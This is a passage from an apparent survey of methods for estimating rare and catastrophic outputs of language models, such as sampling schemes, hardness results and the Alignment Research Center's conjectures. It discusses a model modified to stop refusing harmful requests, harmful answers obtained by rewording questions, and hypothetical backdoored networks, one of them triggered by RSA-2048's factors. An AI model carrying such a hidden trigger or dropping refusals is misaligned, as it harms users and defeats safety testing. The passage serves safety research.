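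The chain needs a probability distribution over activations. The true one is unknown, so the method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to each coordinate separately. Gaussian fits gave a median loss about five times higher during tuning. The worst underestimates were on hexadecimal inputs, and the paper attributes them to errors in the fitted tails, not to slow-moving chains. So this failure does not look like a chain trapped on one side of a first-order transition.

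*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text as the model writes it. The method pauses generation at intervals and shifts the sampling budget towards partial texts that look more likely to end in the rare event, based on the model's internal representations. All samples come from the original model, so there is no second distribution to train.

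### Rare answers to a fixed question

In deployment, models usually choose each token at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured the effect by asking five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 random tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

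The paper estimates the probability for each question by importance sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. Mixing in some of the original model's probabilities, or switching back to the original after the first few tokens, keeps the correction weights from becoming extreme. The method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$.

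The share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose steadily with the number of tries. This average could rise steadily even if the probability for one question changed suddenly, because probabilities differ so widely across questions. Individual probabilities changed greatly when another model reworded the question. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia was $9.3\times10^{-7}$, but it was 0.19 for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Because a rewording is not a small step along a scale, these jumps cannot show whether the probability would change abruptly over small steps. The smallest estimates, some below $10^{-11}$, are also far too small to check with 10,000 brute-force samples.

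Yang and colleagues estimate rarer events by training the sampling distribution. They start from a copy of the model and adjust its weights using a differentiable stand-in for the rare event and a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested this on more than 300 events, with reference probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model.

The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included, for events that require particular tokens to appear and have probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates of such events were accurate to within a factor of about 16. Yang and colleagues caution that one cannot prove from the weights in a sample that it covers every route to the event.

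### Tilting a story-writing model

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses the staged approach closest to the physicists' original. It studies TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. The model continues a fixed opening for 100 tokens. One of the paper's two scores is a readability index that estimates the age needed to understand a text, so a high value means that the output is above a children's reading level.

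Their sampler comes from molecular simulation. It cuts the current text at a random point, lets the model rewrite everything after the cut, and accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\left(1,e^{t\Delta\varphi}\right),$$

where $\Delta\varphi$ is the change in the score. The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule. The chain went through ten increasingly strong tilts in each direction, with 40,000 steps at each. A standard method from chemistry then combined all the samples by solving for every $Z(t)$ at once.

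This method reached probability densities several orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million ordinary samples did, using about the same number of generated tokens. Some values in the tails changed by nearly 100% when the runs were twice as long, so only their order of magnitude is reliable.

The estimated distribution was smooth, and all neighbouring tilts passed the overlap test, which required a value of at least 0.03. At strong tilts, however, chains often got stuck in highly repetitive text, such as a completion that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. The model gave such texts a high probability even though their readability scores were far beyond those in the training data. Dorman and colleagues capped the score at 15, partly to reduce this problem, and discarded the tilts at which parallel chains disagreed.

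A first-order transition would produce a separate group of texts that chains enter and cannot leave. A simpler explanation is that chains get stuck because cutting and rewriting a text rarely changes its beginning and usually destroys whatever made it extreme. All the texts in these tests were 100 tokens long, so there is no evidence that the effect sharpens with length. Dorman and colleagues do not claim to have found a transition, but they recommend spacing tilts more closely wherever one occurs.

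Yang and colleagues tested this kind of sampler on events with known probabilities and found that it produced no examples of those rarer than about $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to isolated groups of texts that local changes rarely reach, as in the shouting example.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri estimate failure rates without sampling any failures from the model itself. They use Qwen 3 4B and a version of it modified to stop refusing harmful requests. They mix the two models' logits for each token using a parameter $\alpha$, where $\alpha=0$ gives the modified model and $\alpha=1$ the original. They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common, and extrapolate to $\alpha=1$.

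The logarithm of the compliance rate was nearly linear in $\alpha$ wherever the rate was below 50%. A simple case suggests why. If compliance depends on one choice between two tokens, the log odds are the difference between the tokens' logits, which is exactly linear in $\alpha$. Small probabilities nearly equal their odds, so the log probability is also nearly linear.

This experiment comes closest to directly testing for a break. The procedure changes $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05 and, in its main version, samples 100 answers at each value. If compliance fell from above 50% to well below 1% in a single step, there would be too few points to fit a line, and the program would return a default value of $10^{-6}$. It returned this default for fewer than 1 in 100 prompts on average, so sudden drops of this size were rare.

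The reported reduction of up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling is for a narrower task than estimating probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with no compliant answer in 100 tries and tested whether each method could identify which ones would produce one in 100,000 tries. A method can do well at this by ranking the prompts correctly, even if its probabilities are wrong. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling in that comparison drew directly from the modified model, without the tuning that had produced the 10- to 20-fold reductions.

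Extrapolating a straight line can mislead if there are two ways to fail. Suppose one kind of compliance has a rate of 50% at $\alpha=0.5$ and falls tenfold with each increase of 0.1 in $\alpha$, while another starts at 0.1% and halves over the same interval. With 100 answers at each point, nearly all the measurable compliance is of the first kind, and the line predicts a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ at $\alpha=1$. The true rate is about seven times higher, because most compliance there is of the second kind.

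## Do the hardness theorems rule out good heuristic estimators?

Estimates of how often language models produce rare outputs are often wrong by a factor of ten or more. The hardness theorems suggest a pessimistic explanation, which is that no fast estimator could do well. The argument has three premises:

1. The probability of a rare output is a partition function.
2. Some partition functions are NP-hard to approximate.
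3. The networks that people care about include such hard cases.

If all three are true, no fast estimator works on all of those networks unless NP = RP.

### From hard graphs to trained networks

For any network that runs on a digital computer, the probability of a rare output can be written as a normalized partition function. Let a configuration list the $n$ input bits and every intermediate bit of the computation. Its weight is 1 if each logic gate's output agrees with its inputs and the final output has the rare property, and 0 otherwise. The input bits determine all the later bits, so the partition function $Z$ is the number of inputs that produce the property, and $p=Z/2^n$ for uniformly random inputs. The weight is a product of one factor per gate, much as the hard-core weight is a product over vertices and edges. The same construction works for every computer program, so it gives no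 information specific to neural networks.

Sly's theorem and its successors prove the premise about hardness, so the conclusion depends on the claim that the networks of interest include hard cases. Networks can express hard cases, since edge units reproduce any hard-core model and clause units encode any 3-SAT formula. Training may or may not produce such weights, and none of the theorems in the earlier sections applies to trained weights.

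NP-hardness is also a property of infinite families of problems. For one network with fixed weights and a fixed input distribution, $p$ is a single number, so there is a one-line program that prints it. A hardness theorem about trained networks would have to cover all the networks that a training procedure can output, at every size, and show that an NP-hard problem can be encoded in them. This might not be difficult if the training data can be arbitrary, because someone could train a network to imitate the edge units of a hard graph, but people don't choose web text that way.

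Cryptography provides a more serious reason for pessimism, because a fast procedure can generate its hard cases at random. A pseudorandom generator is a function $G$ that stretches a random $n$-bit seed into $2n$ bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist. Suppose a network stores a string $y$ of $2n$ bits, reads an $n$-bit input $s$, and fires exactly when $G(s)=y$. If $y$ is made by applying $G$ to a secret seed, at least one input fires and $p\ge2^{-n}$. If $y$ is drawn at random, $p$ is almost certainly 0, because $G$ produces at most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ possible strings. A fast estimator that used only the weights and estimated $p$ to within any multiplicative factor would tell the two cases apart and break the generator.

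So a simple, fast procedure can produce networks whose rare outputs nobody can estimate from the weights. The example does not show that gradient descent on ordinary data produces such networks. The builder also knows the answer, which matters for estimators that can use a record of how the network was produced.

### Why the matching sampling principle survives

The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is compatible with Sly's theorem because it requires only that an estimator's squared error be no larger than that of random sampling in the same time. For example, an edge-unit network with 1,000 fair input bits, each feeding six hidden units, lies above the threshold, and disjoint edges give $p\le(3/4)^{250}\approx6\times10^{-32}$. As with random halfspaces, always answering 0 meets the requirement until the sampling budget reaches about $1/p$ runs, which is more than $10^{31}$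 here. For larger budgets, the principle allows the estimator at least that much time, which is exponential in the number of inputs. Sly's theorem restricts only polynomial-time algorithms.

Breaking the rare event into common ones does not get around this. The product formula for $1/Z$ has $n$ factors, none of them small, but each is an average over a Gibbs distribution. Above $\lambda_c$, no efficient algorithm can sample from these distributions on every graph unless NP = RP. Applying the principle to each factor would therefore only match a sampler that takes exponential time.

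The principle could therefore be true and still give no useful estimate of a tiny probability. Alignment Research Center illustrates the obstacle to a stronger conjecture with a circuit that has 100 input bits but uses only ten of them, and whose outputs on the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits are effectively random. With time for 512 runs, a mechanistic estimator can check half the combinations and assume that the others average one half. Its squared error is then about $1.2\times10^{-4}$, against $4.9\times10^{-4}$ for 512 random runs. This gain is only a factor of four, the smallest for any number of runs.

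For about six months, the Center pursued a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a little. The squared error of sampling falls like $1/N$, so its sum over all budgets $N$ is infinite. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could make this sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is possible for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random $k$-SAT formula. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general conjecture, and the team verified it in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample is stated in terms of the number of evaluations of random functions, so extending it to running time may require a hardness assumption.

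Hilton and colleagues say that the counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle. They had wanted the stronger conjecture because it would have replaced the undefined word "mechanistic" with a formal test that AI systems could work towards. The conjecture would not have helped much with rare outputs, since a logarithmic speed-up makes little difference to a task that needs $10^{31}$ runs.

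### Lower bounds are easier to certify than upper bounds

Under the principle, the estimator also receives advice, an explanation written for the particular network. Short advice can be useful even when estimation is NP-hard, because it could state $\ln p$ to a few digits. However, complexity theory does restrict advice that a sceptic can check.

Consider the hard graphs of Sly and Sun. They start from a graph $H$ with $m$ vertices, each with three neighbours, and join fixed-size gadgets into a larger graph whose partition function satisfies, up to a small correction,

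$$A\,2^{-m}g^{2k\,\text{MaxCut}(H)}\;\le\;Z\;\le\;A\,g^{2k\,\text{MaxCut}(H)}.$$

Here $g>1$, $k$ sets the number of connections between gadgets, and $A$ is easy to compute. A cut of $H$ with $s$ edges is a short certificate that $Z\ge A\,2^{-m}g^{2ks}$, which anyone can check by counting the edges. With $\Delta=3$, $\lambda=5$ and $k=100$, each extra edge in the cut raises this lower bound by a factor of about $10^{32}$.

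Now suppose that every true upper bound on $Z$ also had a short certificate. Max-Cut is hard even to approximate, which means that there are constants $a>b$ and a fast way of translating any problem in NP into a graph $H$ such that

- if the answer is "yes", $H$ has a cut with at least $am$ edges, so $Z\ge A\,2^{-m}g^{2kam}$;
- if the answer is "no", no cut has more than $bm$ edges, so $Z\le A\,g^{2kbm}$.

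With $k$ chosen so that $g^{2k(a-b)}>2$, the two ranges of $Z$ do not overlap, and a certificate that $Z\le A\,g^{2kbm}$ proves that the answer is "no". Every "no" answer to an NP problem would then have a short proof that a computer could check quickly. Problems with this property form the class coNP, so NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The argument still works if the certified bound is too high by a factor of $e^{cN}$, where $N$ is the number of vertices in the joined graph and $c$ is a small enough constant.

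For the edge-unit network, $p$ is $Z$ divided by a known number. Short certificates can therefore show that the network fires often, but unless NP = coNP, they cannot always show that it fires rarely.

The asymmetry is not limited to these graphs. Goldwasser and Sipser described a general way to prove lower bounds in 1986. A sceptic picks a random function that sorts all inputs into $K$ buckets, picks one bucket at random, and asks for an input in it that makes the network fail. With a suitable kind of random function, such an input exists at least half the time if the network fails on $K$ or more inputs, and at most a quarter of the time if it fails on fewer than $K/4$. Repeating the test distinguishes the two cases. Finding these inputs may be very hard, but checking them takes only a modest number of network runs, even if $p$ is $10^{-30}$. No comparable test always works for upper bounds,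 unless another widely held belief of complexity theory is false.

Showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, which is harder to certify than a lower bound. But the obstacle applies only to bounds that are nearly tight on the worst cases. On a random graph with 300 vertices and six neighbours per vertex, the edge-unit network with fair bits fires with probability around $10^{-44}$. A list of 75 disjoint edges certifies only that $p\le4\times10^{-10}$. That bound is too high by more than thirty orders of magnitude, but it might be enough for a safety argument.

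### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

One way around this obstacle is to accept certificates that are occasionally wrong. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are circuits whose gates each map different inputs to different outputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which reads a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that

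- for every $C$ with property $P$, some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

Property $P$ would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random permutation. With $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, have the property for a clear reason. The conjecture is essentially that every circuit with the property has it for a reason short enough to write down.

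The Center first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could test this property without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling would not find violations of property $P$, because only about one input in $2^n$ violates it in a typical circuit.

Deciding whether a circuit has property $P$ is coNP-hard. Given any circuit $D$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit, we can build a circuit $C$ that leaves $(x,y,z)$ unchanged if $D(x)=1$ and flips every bit of $z$ otherwise. An input that ends in zeros produces an output that ends in zeros exactly when $D(x)=1$, so $C$ has property $P$ exactly when $D$ never outputs 1. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The conjecture is much weaker because it allows mistakes on up to 1% of random circuits.

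These mistakes are unavoidable for a verifier of this kind. If a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest, only $2^n$ different cases remain, so the circuit has property $P$ by chance about 37% of the time. The verifier has to accept the circuits that have $P$ by chance, but the only evidence it can use may be structure that they share with the circuits that lack $P$.

The conjecture is much weaker than the claim that rare output probabilities are easy to estimate. It concerns a single yes-or-no property, chosen to be extremely unlikely by chance, and requires nothing on circuits where the property narrowly fails. It also requires only that $\pi$ exist, not that anyone can find it. On Sly's graphs, by contrast, the problem is to distinguish values of $Z$ that all look ordinary.

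Refuting the conjecture would be very hard. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that if NP = coNP, a verifier that never makes a mistake exists, so a refutation would imply NP ≠ coNP and hence P ≠ NP. Its author still leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. The Center believes the conjecture, but expects that if it is true, it is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, since a proof would have to rule out circuits that have property $P$ by luck.

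### Advice from the training process

The matching sampling principle does not require the estimator to be able to check its advice. The Center gives the example of someone who tries many values of the parameters $\theta$ and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what one would expect from its structure. Among $2^{1000}$ random functions, the most extreme average is about 37 standard deviations from the expected one. The advice can include the size of this deviation, but it cannot include a short proof. Requiring proof would mean multiplying the estimator's allowed time by about the length of $\theta$, which the Center doubts would be practical for large networks.

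Giving up verification avoids the coNP obstacle but weakens the guarantee. In the version the Center calls "train and explain", an explaining algorithm sees the same random choices as the training algorithm and writes the explanation during training, taking at most a constant factor longer than training itself. The estimator must then match sampling on average over the randomness of training. This provides evidence that the method works for networks trained this way, but doesn't prove that it works for any particular one.

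Watching the training process also matters because finished weights can hide how a network works. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting programs so that no fast algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated a network's weights in this way. The principle could still hold for such a network, because the original program could serve as the advice. Nobody could recover that program from the weights, but an observer who had watched the rewriting would already have it. Similarly, someone who had watched the network that stores $y$ being built would know whether the builder had used a secret seed.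 The plan doesn't help with a network whose training nobody recorded.

The Center does not yet know what form the advice should take. One idea starts from AlphaZero, a network that learned to play games only by playing against itself. A short program and a random seed can reproduce its weights, so in a sense they are a complete explanation of the network, but running the program means repeating the training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

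The most concrete progress is on a network with a very wide random first layer and a trained second layer. Cumulant propagation is unsuitable because training can make high-order cumulants the largest. Instead, the Center approximates the input to the final activation function by a polynomial in the network's inputs and supplies arrays of its coefficients as advice. These arrays fit in the advice as long as the sampling budget is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. Computing the output's cumulants from them requires summing an infinite series, a problem the Center had only partly solved as of November 2025. In June 2026 it still did not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and it wrote that continued failure on simple cases would be a huge red flag.

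### The odds of finding explanations

Paul Christiano, who returned to the Center as executive director in 2026, makes the case for its approach in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The approach depends on two bets. The first, which Christiano considers very likely to be true, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Computational experiments sometimes surprise mathematicians or physicists, as when a search algorithm succeeds 99% of the time and they expected 1%. In essentially every case, they have eventually understood the experiment well enough to predict the result.

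The riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, so perhaps it can also find their explanations. Christiano puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50". He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The Alignment Research Center's older post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified finding explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

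The second bet has to exclude cases like Sly's graphs. The large $Z$ of a joined graph has a short explanation, a good cut of $H$, but finding the cut can be far harder than building the graph. Christiano's hypothesis could still hold for phenomena found by a search process such as gradient descent, because the search leaves a record. The history of mathematics is only indirect evidence for this, since mathematicians mostly study phenomena they have some hope of understanding.

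David Matolcsi worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he doubts that anyone can create a formal language for heuristic arguments, which would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics. His greatest concern is facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words appeared together in its training data. If an explanation may treat that as a brute fact, it is unclear why it may not also treat "the model behaves well when tested" as one. An algorithm that searches for explanations might also waste its computing budget deriving the theory of gravity from a model that has learned only that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth.

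In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had just returned to the Center wrote that its position had changed. In a purely computational setting, it now aims to explain everything. For example, it should be possible to predict from a chess network's weights how much losing a queen reduces its chance of winning. Only facts about the outside world count as brute facts, and simpler ones are preferable. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher acknowledges that separating facts about the data from facts about the computation still takes real work.

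Matolcsi's objections to low probability estimation do not depend on NP-hardness. In one example, a chatbot receives ten random dictionary words and writes at least 100 words in response. Matolcsi considers it impossible to estimate reliably the chance that the response ends with "I want to kill you", because so many unlikely routes lead to that ending. In another, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A random 1,024-bit string is one of those factors with probability about $10^{-308}$. Even a perfect estimator would return a number that small, and training the model to lower it would have almost no effect. The model would still misbehave once someone factored RSA-2048 and showed it the factors.

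Christiano thinks that if the Center's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. One reply beneath *Returning to ARC* says that the Center cannot yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining its AlgZoo models, tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, would be a huge milestone.
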